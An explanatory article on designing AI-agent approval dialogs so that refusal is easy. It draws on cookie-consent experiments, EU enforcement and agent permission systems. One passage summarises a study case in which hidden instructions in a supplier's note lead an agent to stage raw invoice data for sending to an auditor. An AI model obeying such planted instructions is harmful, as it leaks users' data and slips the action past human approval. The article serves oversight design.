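# Designing Approval Dialogs So That People Can Refuse

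## What an approval dialog asks and what answers it can receive

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act for a user, for example by searching an inbox, editing files, running commands or changing database records. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many products ask a person for permission first. The screen, card or terminal prompt that carries the request is an approval dialog, and the person who answers it is the approver. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval of this kind in 15 of them, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

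In a hypothetical example, a developer tells an agent to remove the test accounts from a company's customer database. The agent searches for accounts whose email address contains "test", finds 1,204, and asks for permission to delete those rows and edit 37 files that refer to them. The search term was too broad, so four of the rows belong to real customers, including one with the surname Testa. If the approver says yes, those four customers lose their accounts.

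### How a tool call reaches a person

The language model in this example cannot delete anything by itself. It outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the request is a database command with the condition that selects the rows. A separate program, the host application, runs the model, receives the tool call, and either carries it out or withholds it. An approval dialog works only because the host application can hold a tool call indefinitely and the model has no other way to reach the database.

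Many tool calls never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter with three stages. Rules that forbid an action come first and have absolute priority, rules that permit low-risk actions come next, and whatever neither set covers goes to a human. Anthropic's developer guide for applications built on its Claude models gives much the same order but adds a check of the session's general permission mode between the two sets of rules. A standing grant, which is a saved permission such as "always allow", takes effect during this filtering. If the developer had granted one for database commands last week, the 1,204 rows would be deleted without any dialog.

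Other systems sort actions by whether the user could undo them. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. For actions marked "maybe", such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether the user should see the request.

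Once the decision falls to a person, the host application pauses. In Anthropic's design it calls a function that the application's developer has written, passes it the tool's name and inputs, and waits until that function returns an answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* breaks the same event into four steps:

1. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool.
2. The application receives the list of interruptions, together with a saved state of the run.
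3. The application approves or rejects the pending items.
4. The same run resumes from the saved state.

The application can store that state and load it again later, so a slow answer does not force the software to guess one.

The answer returns along the same path as the request. If the person approves, the tool runs. In Anthropic's design, it runs with exactly the inputs the model requested unless the application has changed them. If the person refuses, the tool does not run, and the model receives a message that explains why and may suggest an alternative. No rows are deleted from the database while the request is waiting for an answer.

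### Three requests that look alike on screen

The same card, with a few lines of text and two or three buttons, can be used for three different requests, and a yes means something different for each.

A permission prompt concerns an action that is ready to run, as in "Delete 1,204 rows and edit 37 files?" The inputs already exist, so the host application can show exactly what approval would do. Most of the 15 products that Wang and colleagues examined ask about single commands or single calls. The test-accounts request fits that pattern poorly because it requires one answer for both a deletion and a set of file edits. An approver who objects to the deletion must also reject the edits or ask the agent to split the request.

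A request to approve a plan comes earlier, before the agent has worked out the details. For the test accounts, it might read "Find the accounts, delete them, and clean up the files that mention them." The developer would see nothing to object to, because neither the number 1,204 nor the list with the four customers on it exists yet. What an acceptance covers depends on the system. Magentic-UI starts work only after the user presses "Accept" or types the word, and its check on irreversible actions still interrupts individual steps afterwards. ACE, an academic design in the survey by Wang and colleagues, replaces the step-by-step prompts with a single decision on an abstract plan. With such a design and no further checks, the developer could refuse only before anyone knew which rows the search would return.

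An agent asks a clarifying question to get information. The answer to "Do accounts created by former employees count as test accounts?" is neither safe nor unsafe; it shapes what the agent proposes next but authorizes nothing. In Anthropic's guide, permission requests and clarifying questions go through the same function, and the developer has to check the tool's name to tell them apart. The model also writes both the question and the options, so it could offer "Yes, delete them all". A person who chose that would be stating a preference about a group of accounts without having seen any of the rows, so the host application should still show a permission prompt before the deletion runs. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used toolkit for building agents, separates the answers by type. A person can approve, edit or reject a proposed action, and a fourth answer, "respond",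 is for tools designed to ask the user something.

### The four outcomes

A permission prompt can end in four ways. Only the first authorizes the action.

| Outcome | What the approver does | What happens to the 1,204 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Uses a control meant for saying yes | The host application deletes them |
| Rejection | Uses a control meant for saying no | They stay, and the agent learns of the refusal |
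| Dismissal | Closes or leaves the dialog without choosing | They stay |
| No response | Nothing; the dialog remains open | They stay while the request waits |

If a person dismisses the dialog or never responds, the host application has no decision. Someone who closes the dialog may mean no, may intend to return to it later, or may have pressed Escape by accident. Someone who never responds may not have seen the request. Neither dismissal nor silence is evidence of consent to the action. A system that withholds the action unless it has a valid approval is fail-closed, and one that goes ahead without it is fail-open. Published rules for agent software tend to favor fail-closed systems. For example, the Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*, part of a common interface between coding agents and the programs people use to run them, forbids the agent to proceed after a dismissal.

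Real dialogs offer more buttons than these four outcomes suggest, but the extra buttons fit the scheme. An approver who edits the request down to 1,200 rows has authorized the smaller deletion and refused the original one. A rejection with a comment is still a rejection. The "always allow" button is the awkward case because it combines an approval with a standing grant, which covers requests that nobody has seen yet. In the products Wang and colleagues surveyed, the most common set of answers was a yes-or-no choice with this kind of memory option.

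Simple programs often merge some of the outcomes. In the sample code that accompanies Anthropic's guide, the user types "y" to approve, and any other input counts as a denial. A typing mistake then means only that the request has to be repeated, whereas under the opposite rule four customers could lose their accounts. However, the model may receive a refusal that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation distinguishes an unanswered request from a refused one. If the application answers only some of several pending requests, the answered calls can continue, while the others stay pending and pause the run again.

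### Two errors and how to count them

An approver can err by approving a request that deserved refusal or by refusing a harmless one. To count these errors, someone must first define which requests deserve refusal. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) instructs a language model standing in for the human approver to approve only what the user asked for, and to deny anything the user did not ask for or that could harm the user. Under this rule, the test-accounts request should be denied because the developer asked to remove test accounts and four of these accounts are not test accounts. The harm condition requires some judgment, because almost any deletion could harm somebody, and an approver who applied it literally would also refuse the 1,200 legitimate deletions.

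Sometimes the dialog does not contain what the approver needs to apply the rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Midway through the task, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is unsafe because of the file's history, which a prompt showing only the next step leaves out, so even a careful approver could wrongly approve it.

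For requests that someone has sorted into unsafe and harmless, two rates describe how approvers did:

> unsafe approval rate = unsafe requests approved ÷ all unsafe requests
>
> legitimate approval rate = harmless requests approved ÷ all harmless requests

A good interface keeps the unsafe approval rate low and the legitimate approval rate high. The share of harmless requests that people wrongly refuse is 100% minus the legitimate approval rate. Hossain and colleagues report the two rates together because an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate by making people reject everything.

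Suppose an agent makes 20 requests in a day, 4 unsafe and 16 harmless, and three approvers each answer all 20.

| Approver | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 4 of 20 |
| Approves everything | 4 of 4 (100%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 16 of 20 |
| Reads each request | 1 of 4 (25%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 17 of 20 |

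Judged only by the unsafe approval rate, the first approver is perfect, because they refuse every request. A dialog could produce that behaviour by showing a red warning on every request, or by putting the approve button five steps away. The agent would then do no useful work, and its user would have good reason to switch the dialogs off. Wang and colleagues list products with a mode that skips all approvals.

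The last column can also mislead. The approver who says yes to everything gets 16 answers right, only one fewer than the approver who reads, because most of the requests were harmless. Both overall accuracy and the approval rate depend on the mix of requests. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive approver will approve 95% of all requests. A company can use its logs to measure how often users press "approve", but it can't calculate either error rate until someone has judged which requests were unsafe.

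The two rates also show that a safer interface can lead people to refuse more legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces on 80 volunteers. The unsafe approval rate fell from 55.0% with the barest prompt to 24.2% with the one that assembled the most evidence, while the legitimate approval rate fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which neither rate measures. If the developer wrongly refuses a harmless edit, the agent can ask again a minute later, but if the developer approves the deletion and the company has no backup, the rows cannot be recovered. A quick check offers little protection, since someone who checks 20 of the 1,204 rows at random will miss all four customers more than nine times in ten.

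For refusal to be a real option in a case like this, the dialog and the software behind it would have to meet seven conditions:

- Rejecting takes no more effort than approving.
- No answer is already ticked, highlighted or tied to the Enter key when the dialog opens.
- Closing the dialog never counts as approval.
- Silence never counts as approval either, however long it lasts.
- A rejection holds after the dialog has gone, so that the agent cannot reach the same result by another route.
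- The destructive parts of the request stay in view, with a canonical summary, which fixed rules produce from the exact action and which the agent has no hand in writing.
- The approver can search a line-by-line view of every change, and a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content, ties the approval to that content and no other.

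## Making rejection as easy as approval

For the developer in the test-accounts example, refusing the deletion should take no more effort than allowing it. Controls that meet this condition are symmetric. Effort takes several forms, so a dialog that places the two buttons side by side can still make rejection harder in some other way.

### Six places to look for extra effort

Each row below is a separate check, with an example of how the test-accounts dialog could fail it.

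| Dimension | What to check | How the dialog could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Rejecting takes no more presses than approving | "Approve" is on the card, while "Reject" sits behind "More options" |
| Typing | Rejecting requires no text | The developer must enter a reason before the rejection counts |
| Extra confirmations | Rejecting triggers no second question | "Are you sure? The agent will stop working." |
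| Size and colour | Both buttons have the same size and contrast | "Approve" is a solid blue button, and "Reject" is small grey text |
| Wording | Both labels state what will happen, without judging it | "Clean up the database" against "Leave it cluttered" |
| Keyboard reach | Rejecting takes no more keystrokes than approving | "Y" approves, but rejecting takes four presses of Tab and one of the space bar |

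Most of the evidence about such failures comes from cookie notices, the pop-ups in which websites ask to store small tracking files on a visitor's device. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites, in which 86% of the sites that offered a "reject" option used visual nudging to encourage acceptance. Such a site can let visitors reject in as few steps as they accept and still use colour to steer them towards accepting.

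A click count doesn't include scrolling. The protocol in *The Privacy Placebo* (2026) therefore records how far a person must scroll, and how often the keyboard focus must move, before they can see and use an alternative to accepting. A "Reject All" button cut off at the bottom edge of a scrolling window does not count as available until the person has scrolled to it. An agent's dialog could easily have the same fault. If the test-accounts card keeps "Approve" fixed at the top and puts "Reject" below the list of 37 files, each answer takes one click, but the person must scroll to reach "Reject".

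An agent can use a typed reason for a rejection. A comment such as "Four of these rows are real customers" identifies what to fix, which a bare no does not. A comment box is therefore worth having, as long as the reject button works when the box is empty. Requiring a reason makes rejection more work, and the approver may not yet be able to explain what is wrong.

### Counting steps, inputs and prompts

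Awakan, Aroonwechkul and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning Trust*, offer a way to put numbers on the first three rows. They study credit card services that let people join in a few taps and then make it laborious to cancel. For each process they count steps (S), such as opening a menu or moving to the next page; inputs (I), the fields a user must fill in; and prompts (P), interruptions such as warnings and retention offers. The cost of the process is a weighted sum:

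> C = w_s·S + w_i·I + w_p·P

The weights represent how burdensome each kind of action is. Awakan and colleagues use illustrative weights of 1.0 for a step, 1.5 for an input and 2.0 for a prompt.

The same calculation can be used to compare approving with rejecting in an approval dialog. Suppose the test-accounts card has an "Approve" button that takes effect at once. To reject, the developer opens a menu, selects "Reject", types a reason and answers a second confirmation.

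| Answer | Steps | Inputs | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reject | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 5.5 |

By this measure, rejecting takes five and a half times as much effort as approving. But the ratio depends on the weights, and no study has established what they should be. Someone who thinks a second confirmation is trivial would give it less weight and get a smaller ratio.

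Awakan and colleagues get around this problem with a short proof. Applied to the dialog, it starts from the difference between the two costs:

> C_reject − C_approve = w_s(S_reject − S_approve) + w_i(I_reject − I_approve) + w_p(P_reject − P_approve)

The weights on steps, inputs and prompts cannot be negative, so if rejecting takes no more of each than approving, it is no harder under any weights. If rejecting takes more of even one, a critic can put all the weight on that one, and rejecting comes out as harder. An auditor can therefore ignore the weights and compare the number of steps, inputs and prompts directly.

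The three comparisons also identify a dialog that would wrongly pass on the total. Suppose the developer must press a button and type the database's name to approve, which scores 2.5, but can reject in two steps, which scores 2.0. Rejection is easier by this total. But if typing a word counts for only 0.5, approval scores 1.5 and rejection is again harder. The dialog fails when each count is compared separately, because rejecting takes an extra step and the typing required for approval can't offset it.

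A designer could make rejection as easy as approval by making both tedious, with two confirmations for each. Awakan and colleagues address this with fixed limits on the steps and prompts needed to leave, however long it took to join. A reasonable limit for rejecting a tool call would be one step, with no inputs and no prompts.

The formula leaves out the last three rows of the table. Its creators call it a necessary floor and add two separate checks, one for equal size and styling and one for neutral wording. Their counts come from one of them going through a prototype, so they have no evidence about users. The formula also leaves out the work of reading. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the least detailed prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's actions, although participants only had to approve or deny both times.

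It also leaves out what a person loses by refusing. The test-accounts request bundles the deletion with the file edits, so a developer who rejects the request loses both, even if the reject button is as easy to press as the approve button.

### Experiments on moving the reject button

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested the effect of an extra step. The GDPR is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which sets the conditions for valid consent. They asked 40 people living in the United States, most of them young and university-educated, to install a browser extension and browse as usual. The extension inserted a cookie notice at every fourth web address, and participants answered according to their own preferences.

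Some notices had "Accept all" and "Reject all" on the first page, while others had only "Accept all" there and let people refuse only on a later page. Each participant saw each version four times. Removing the reject button from the first page raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) when the notice blocked the website, and by 23.1 points when it appeared as a banner that left the website usable.

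People could refuse in every version, but the effect was most likely so large because they rarely looked any further than the first page, where 93.1% of all interactions stayed. Afterwards, 25 participants said their answers did not match the privacy settings they wanted, and they most often blamed the design of the notice. Some felt it had forced them to accept, even though they could have refused on the second page.

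The asymmetric version was also the norm at the time. In a companion survey of 680 popular UK websites, Nouwens and colleagues found that 50.1% had no "Reject all" button and only 12.6% made rejecting take no more clicks than accepting.

A larger pair of experiments complicates the evidence. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, told 228 people in the UK that they were rating the visual design of eight news websites. Every site opened with a cookie notice. On half of the sites, "Manage options" replaced "Do Not Agree", so refusing took an extra step. The notices also varied in the colour of the "Agree" button and in whether an answer was already selected.

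Hiding the refusal had no clear effect. The estimated effect was in the same direction as the one Nouwens and colleagues found, but its uncertainty interval included zero. Participants agreed in 93.8% of cases, and only 4.0% of them ever changed their answer from one site to another. When nearly everybody agrees anyway, making refusal harder can prevent few refusals. The two studies are compatible if the position of the button matters mainly to people who are prepared to refuse. Nouwens and colleagues had more such people in their study, where participants chose "Reject all" in 34.1% of answers.

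Graßl and colleagues then reversed the design for 255 new participants, hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options". The odds of refusing (the number of refusals per agreement) were about two and a half times as high. Agreement across all eight notices fell to 53.2%, partly because some notices had "Do Not Agree" preselected.

The evidence on colour is weaker. A blue button made no notable difference in either of these experiments, whichever answer it favoured. However, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites experiments with more than 80,000 users in which highlighting, together with preselection and the position of the notice, had a relatively high impact. Styling both buttons equally takes almost no extra work, so the mixed evidence is a poor reason to make the reject button grey.

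Users' sense of control is not a reliable measure of how easy a dialog makes it to refuse. In both of their experiments, Graßl and colleagues found that people reported slightly more control when a notice hid one of the answers behind "Manage options". A company that relied on such reports could conclude that its obstructive dialog was the better one.

### How far the cookie results apply to agents

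A person who refuses cookies can usually still read the page, as participants could in the experiments by Graßl and colleagues whichever button they pressed. An approver who refuses a tool call leaves their own task unfinished, which gives them a reason to approve that an equally prominent reject button will not remove. Tracking also does gradual damage that a visitor may never notice, whereas a bad tool call can delete four customers' accounts within a second. Approvers may therefore read more carefully, and careful readers are more likely to look for a hidden reject button.

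The habit of answering from the first screen probably carries over to agent prompts. Both kinds of prompt interrupt somebody who is trying to do something else. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task, such as reorganising a program's login module, can trigger dozens of approval prompts. A developer facing the thirtieth prompt of the afternoon is unlikely to open a menu to look for "Reject". A buried reject button would probably raise approvals of agent actions as well, but there is no basis for expecting the increase to be 22 or 23 points.

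No published experiment appears to have changed only the reject control in an agent's dialog. The closest studies varied other things. Hossain and colleagues changed the information on the prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day, and the conditions differed only in which actions the assistant asked about and which it carried out or blocked without asking. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested two confirmation formats with 48 people across three types of task.

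The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Two groups would answer the same mix of unsafe and harmless requests, one with "Reject" beside "Approve" and the other with "Reject" behind a menu. If the second group approved more of the unsafe requests, that would be the first direct evidence for symmetric controls in agent software. Until someone runs the experiment, the case for these controls rests on evidence from cookie notices and on how little work it takes to put the second button on the card.

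### The legal form of the principle

In *Cookies* (2022), the French data protection regulator CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com did not make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. Accepting took one click on each site, while refusing took five at Google. At Facebook, refusing took a click, a scroll and another click, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2022), counts three clicks at Facebook, so the number of clicks reported can depend on how scrolling is counted.

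The CNIL committee that issued the fines objected to the extra steps required to refuse, which it saw as a way to discourage people from refusing and therefore as an interference with their freedom of consent. It did not dispute that both companies offered a choice. Reed Smith infers that the size of the fines reflected the advertising revenue each company had gained from users who would otherwise have refused. The companies had three months to change their notices. After that, they would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, Schuler (2022) reports in *Flash Data*.

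Enforcement of this kind seems to change what websites build. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 domains over nine months and found that "Reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes the same fault in its 2023 guidelines on deceptive design in social media. It uses the term "longer than necessary" for designs in which a protective setting takes more steps to reach than the invasive alternative.

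On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a reform of EU data rules. It would require that people be able to refuse a consent request "with a single-click button or equivalent means" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*). This would replace the comparison between refusing and approving with a fixed limit on the effort of refusing, similar to the limits that Awakan and colleagues recommend.

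The proposal was not yet law in late June 2026. PPC Land reported that the compromise text national governments were negotiating in the Council kept single-click refusal but dropped a separate plan for browsers to send each user's choice automatically. The European Parliament was still reviewing the proposal, according to GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*, and the two institutions have to agree on a joint text. EU leaders want agreement on all the pending Omnibus packages before the end of the year (Council of the EU, 2026).

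None of these rules covers a request to delete database rows. The EU's AI Act comes closer but requires less. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them, or can disregard, override or reverse their output. The article doesn't limit how much effort this may take. As worded, it could allow a dialog in which rejection has an effort score of 5.5, because the person can still refuse. An agent that tidies a company's customer database probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

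Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*, it was originally due to apply to high-risk systems outside regulated products on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, a separate amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

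### When approval should take more effort

The legal and formal versions of the principle protect only the person who says no, although the word "symmetry" suggests that they protect both choices equally. CNIL penalised companies for making refusal harder than acceptance, and the rule that Awakan and colleagues propose allows leaving to be easier than joining, but never harder. Under this principle, approving a request in a dialog can take more effort than rejecting it, but not less.

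There is a good argument for making approval take slightly more work than rejection. A wrongful rejection causes a delay, but the effects of a wrongful approval can be permanent, so the extra work is worthwhile if it catches mistakes.

The best-known example is typed confirmation, in which software makes a person type the name of a database before deleting it. With the illustrative weights, approval then scores 2.5 and rejection 1.0. An accidental click no longer deletes anything, and a person who believes they are working on a test copy may notice the mistake if they read the name "production" before typing or pasting it. Typed confirmation would fail in the test-accounts case because the mistake is in the selection of rows. The developer would type the correct database name and still delete the four customers.

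Browsers make the safe answer easier by making it more prominent. When a browser cannot verify a website's identity, it shows a certificate warning that lets the user turn back or continue. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) studied redesigned warnings that made the safe choice more prominent. Wang and colleagues cite this work against the view that browsers should have abolished the warnings because most people ignored them. By their account, researchers simplified the language, reduced the number of warnings and made safe defaults automatic, and both compliance and security improved dramatically. Because so much changed at once, the improvement is weak evidence for the effect of prominence alone. Users also lose less by turning back in a browser, where they give up one page, than by refusing in an agent's dialog, where they give up work they asked for.

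*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a design in which a notification on a locked phone lets the user deny a request but not approve it. Elsewhere, the user can approve with one tap only if the host application's own safety check has not flagged the request. A notification has little room to show 1,204 rows, and somebody other than the developer may be holding the phone. That person can delay the agent by pressing "Deny", but an "Approve" button would let them put the accounts at risk. Joshi acknowledges that the design makes approval on a phone slower. It comes from experience with software, mainly Joshi's own, and no user study supports it.

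Critics can fairly object that all three designs will produce needless refusals, since people may say no only because it is closer. The second experiment by Graßl and colleagues partly supports this. When the notices favoured refusal, participants misremembered 15.3% of their choices, compared with 2.6% when the notices favoured agreement. They also reported thinking only slightly more about their answers, 27 on a scale of 100 compared with 21. Many of the additional refusals may have been as automatic as the agreements they replaced. This did little harm in the experiment, because participants gained nothing by agreeing to tracking, but most of an agent's requests may be for things the user wants.

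With the barest prompt, Hossain and colleagues measured approval rates of 55.0% for unsafe requests and 91.7% for harmless ones. If making approval take more effort multiplied the odds of refusal by 2.5 for both kinds, as hiding "Agree" did for cookies, a rough calculation puts the new approval rates at about 33% for unsafe requests and 81% for harmless ones. On a day with 4 unsafe and 16 harmless requests, the approver would on average approve 0.9 fewer unsafe requests and needlessly refuse 1.6 more harmless ones. That is an excellent trade if the unsafe requests are permanent deletions, but a bad one if the worst of them is a minor mistake in a file edit.

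Joshi reports one observation that harmless approval requests pushed people towards the mode with the fewest prompts. An approver who has typed a database name ten times for trivial changes has a strong incentive to look for "always allow". Once they select it, they can no longer refuse the requests it covers.

The objection is a reason to limit the extra effort to actions that nobody can undo. The effort should direct attention to whatever could be wrong with the particular request. In the test-accounts case, the approve button could stay disabled until the developer opens a list of the selected accounts that have placed an order. Opening the list takes about as long as typing a name, and it would show the developer the four customers. If the company keeps earlier versions of its files, the 37 file edits can be undone, so a separate request for them could let the developer approve or reject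 with one press.

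## No answer selected in advance

Even when "Approve" and "Reject" have the same size and colour and each takes one press, the Enter key can already be tied to "Approve" when the dialog opens. In the test-accounts example, a developer who pressed Enter out of habit would then delete four customers' accounts without choosing an answer.

### Three meanings of "default"

An answer selected in advance is often called the default, but the word has two other meanings. A product's defaults can be cautious in two of these senses and careless in the third.

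A preselected default is an answer that is ticked, highlighted or tied to the Enter key before the approver acts. The approver still has to do something, such as press Enter, but does not have to pick an answer.

"Default" can also mean the result when nobody answers. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code that, when on, denies any tool call that would have waited on a permission prompt and lets the agent carry on with its turn (Anthropic, 2026). The default is then refusal, even though no dialog appears and no button is selected.

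The third sense is the mode a product ships in. Anthropic says the feature that lets Claude control a user's desktop is off by default and asks before each action. Other products ship with automatic review, in which software, rather than a person, judges most requests.

A company could advertise an agent as "safe by default" because it ships with approval prompts turned on and takes no action without approval, even though every prompt opens with "Yes" highlighted.

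### Forms of preselection

| Form | How it could look in the test-accounts dialog | What one press then does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | "Also edit the 37 files" has a tick | Approving the deletion approves the edits too |
| Highlighted row | A terminal menu opens with "Yes" highlighted | Enter deletes the rows |
| Enter key tied to approval | Neither button looks selected | Enter deletes the rows |
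| Pre-ticked "always allow" | "Don't ask again for database commands" has a tick | One approval also creates a standing grant |
| Broad scope filled in | "Applies to" contains "all databases" | The approval covers databases outside the request |

The Enter key is the easiest of these to miss in a review because a screenshot doesn't show what it does, so someone has to open the dialog and press it. Awakan and colleagues forbid preselection in their rule on equal styling, separately from their limits on steps and prompts. Keeping them separate is sensible because a dialog in which Enter approves and "N" rejects takes one keystroke either way, and would pass any test that only measures effort.

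If "always allow" is pre-ticked or the default scope is broad, even an approver who has read the request and agrees with it can authorize more than they intended. A scope field needs a default unless the designer makes everyone fill it in. "This command only" is a fair default because it adds nothing to what the agent requested.

### Why preselection changes answers

People tend to keep a preselected answer partly because it takes less effort. In a menu with "Yes" highlighted, approving takes one keystroke, while rejecting takes an arrow key and then Enter. People may also take the selected answer as the designer's recommendation, or as the existing state of affairs, which they would give up by choosing something else. Some people never notice that an answer was selected.

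*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which the option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in version. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average.

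The results vary a lot around the average. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive and two showed the opposite effect, so 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular dialog. Unpublished failures probably do not explain the size of the effect, because the estimate increased when Jachimowicz and colleagues corrected for missing studies.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design suggested a recommendation, made switching difficult, or presented the default as the status quo. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw a recommendation or a status quo. Difficulty of switching made no clear difference, but the ratings were rough and few studies varied it, so this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

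In agent software, the implied recommendation is the most worrying of these. An approver could take a highlighted "Yes" to mean that the host application has checked the request and found it harmless, when it is highlighted only because a programmer put it in the first row. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A developer who lets an agent work on a customer database presumably trusts the tool already, so the default may influence them more.

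Much of this research mixes two meanings of "default". It can mean what happens when a person does nothing, as when a company enrols new employees in a retirement plan unless they object. It can also mean the option selected in advance, such as a highlighted "Yes" in an approval dialog. An approver who does nothing in front of that dialog has not approved the request, at least in a fail-closed system.

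The field experiments in *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) come closer, because visitors had to submit their choices. They ran on a German shopping website, where one experiment divided about 36,000 visitors among nine cookie notices. One notice had a checkbox for each of four optional categories of cookies, including analytics and marketing. The boxes were initially empty for half of the visitors who saw this notice and already ticked for the rest.

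| Share accepting all optional cookies | Boxes empty | Boxes ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping website, among visitors who accepted or declined everything | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot customers' websites, same measure | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The second row comes from about 3 million log entries that Cookiebot, a supplier of cookie notices, shared with the researchers. Cookiebot's customers chose their own settings, so their websites may also have differed in other ways. The shopping website assigned the notices in rotation, so its comparison is more trustworthy.

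Both rows leave out people who ignored the notice. Among all visitors to the shopping website who saw notices with checkboxes, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

An approval dialog is unlikely to show a difference as large as 83 points. When the cookie notice's boxes started empty, a visitor who wanted every cookie had to tick four of them, so the empty boxes made accepting take more effort as well as changing the preselected answer. Visitors also had less to gain by accepting cookies than a developer usually has by approving a request.

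How fast people decide probably matters too. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports four experiments in which preselecting the encouraged answer had more influence when people had little time. According to its abstract, the advantage was trivial or absent with longer decision times. The website's visitors typically took 7 to 8 seconds to submit a notice with checkboxes. The volunteers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues typically took at least twice as long, so preselection might influence them less, while a developer who answers a prompt in two seconds is more susceptible to it.

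### The Planet49 judgment

In 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had two checkboxes. The first, for advertising by post, phone and email, was empty, and people had to tick it to take part. The second was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to set cookies that tracked visits to its advertising partners' websites. The German Federation of Consumer Organisations sued.

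A regional appeal court in Frankfurt sided with Planet49 on the second box, reasoning that users would realise they could untick it and that the text was clear enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret EU law. In *Verbraucherzentrale v. Planet49* (2019), the EU court held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union started from the wording of the law, which says a user must have "given" consent through an "indication" of their wishes. Both words imply that the user does something. EU law also requires consent to be unambiguous. If a user leaves a ticked box alone, nobody can establish afterwards whether they agreed, because they may not have read the text or even seen the box. The rule's history supported this reading, since an earlier version gave users only a right to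 refuse cookies and legislators replaced it in 2009 with a requirement of consent. The ruling applies whether or not the stored information is personal data, according to the Court's press release on the case, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019).

The judgment concerns cookies and does not govern a request to delete database rows, but its argument about evidence applies well here. If the test-accounts dialog has a pre-ticked box for the file edits, the log will record that the developer approved them even if the developer never noticed the box.

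Planet49 also argued that users had consented by pressing the button to enter the lottery. The Court disagreed, because consent must be specific and pressing a button for one purpose does not indicate agreement to another. By the same logic, pressing "Approve" for one deletion does not show that the developer meant to allow every later database command.

A highlighted "Yes" is a harder case. The approver has to press Enter, so the Court's point about passivity doesn't settle whether they approved. That depends on whether they pressed the key in response to the dialog.

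### Stray input

Suppose the developer is typing "Try the staging copy first" to the agent when the test-accounts dialog appears and takes keyboard focus. The result depends on which keys the dialog accepts.

- If the dialog opens with "Yes" highlighted, the Enter at the end of the message approves the deletion.
- If nothing is highlighted but the "Y" key approves, the third letter of "Try" deletes the rows.
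- If "Reject" is selected and the space bar presses the selected button, the space after "Try" refuses the request.
- If the program reads a whole line and approves only when that line is "y", the message counts as a refusal.
- If no key is active until the developer moves to a button, the message is lost but the request stays open.

Removing the highlight only partly solves the problem, because a stray keystroke can also trigger a one-letter shortcut. Delayed activation, which keeps "Approve" inactive for a moment after the dialog opens, helps in both cases.

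Habits from other screens add to the risk. In Claude Code 2.1.183, Anthropic changed the settings menu so that Enter and the space bar both change the selected setting. People who get used to this may press the same keys in a permission prompt. The release also fixed a bug that sent keystrokes to the wrong part of the screen while a new agent was starting.

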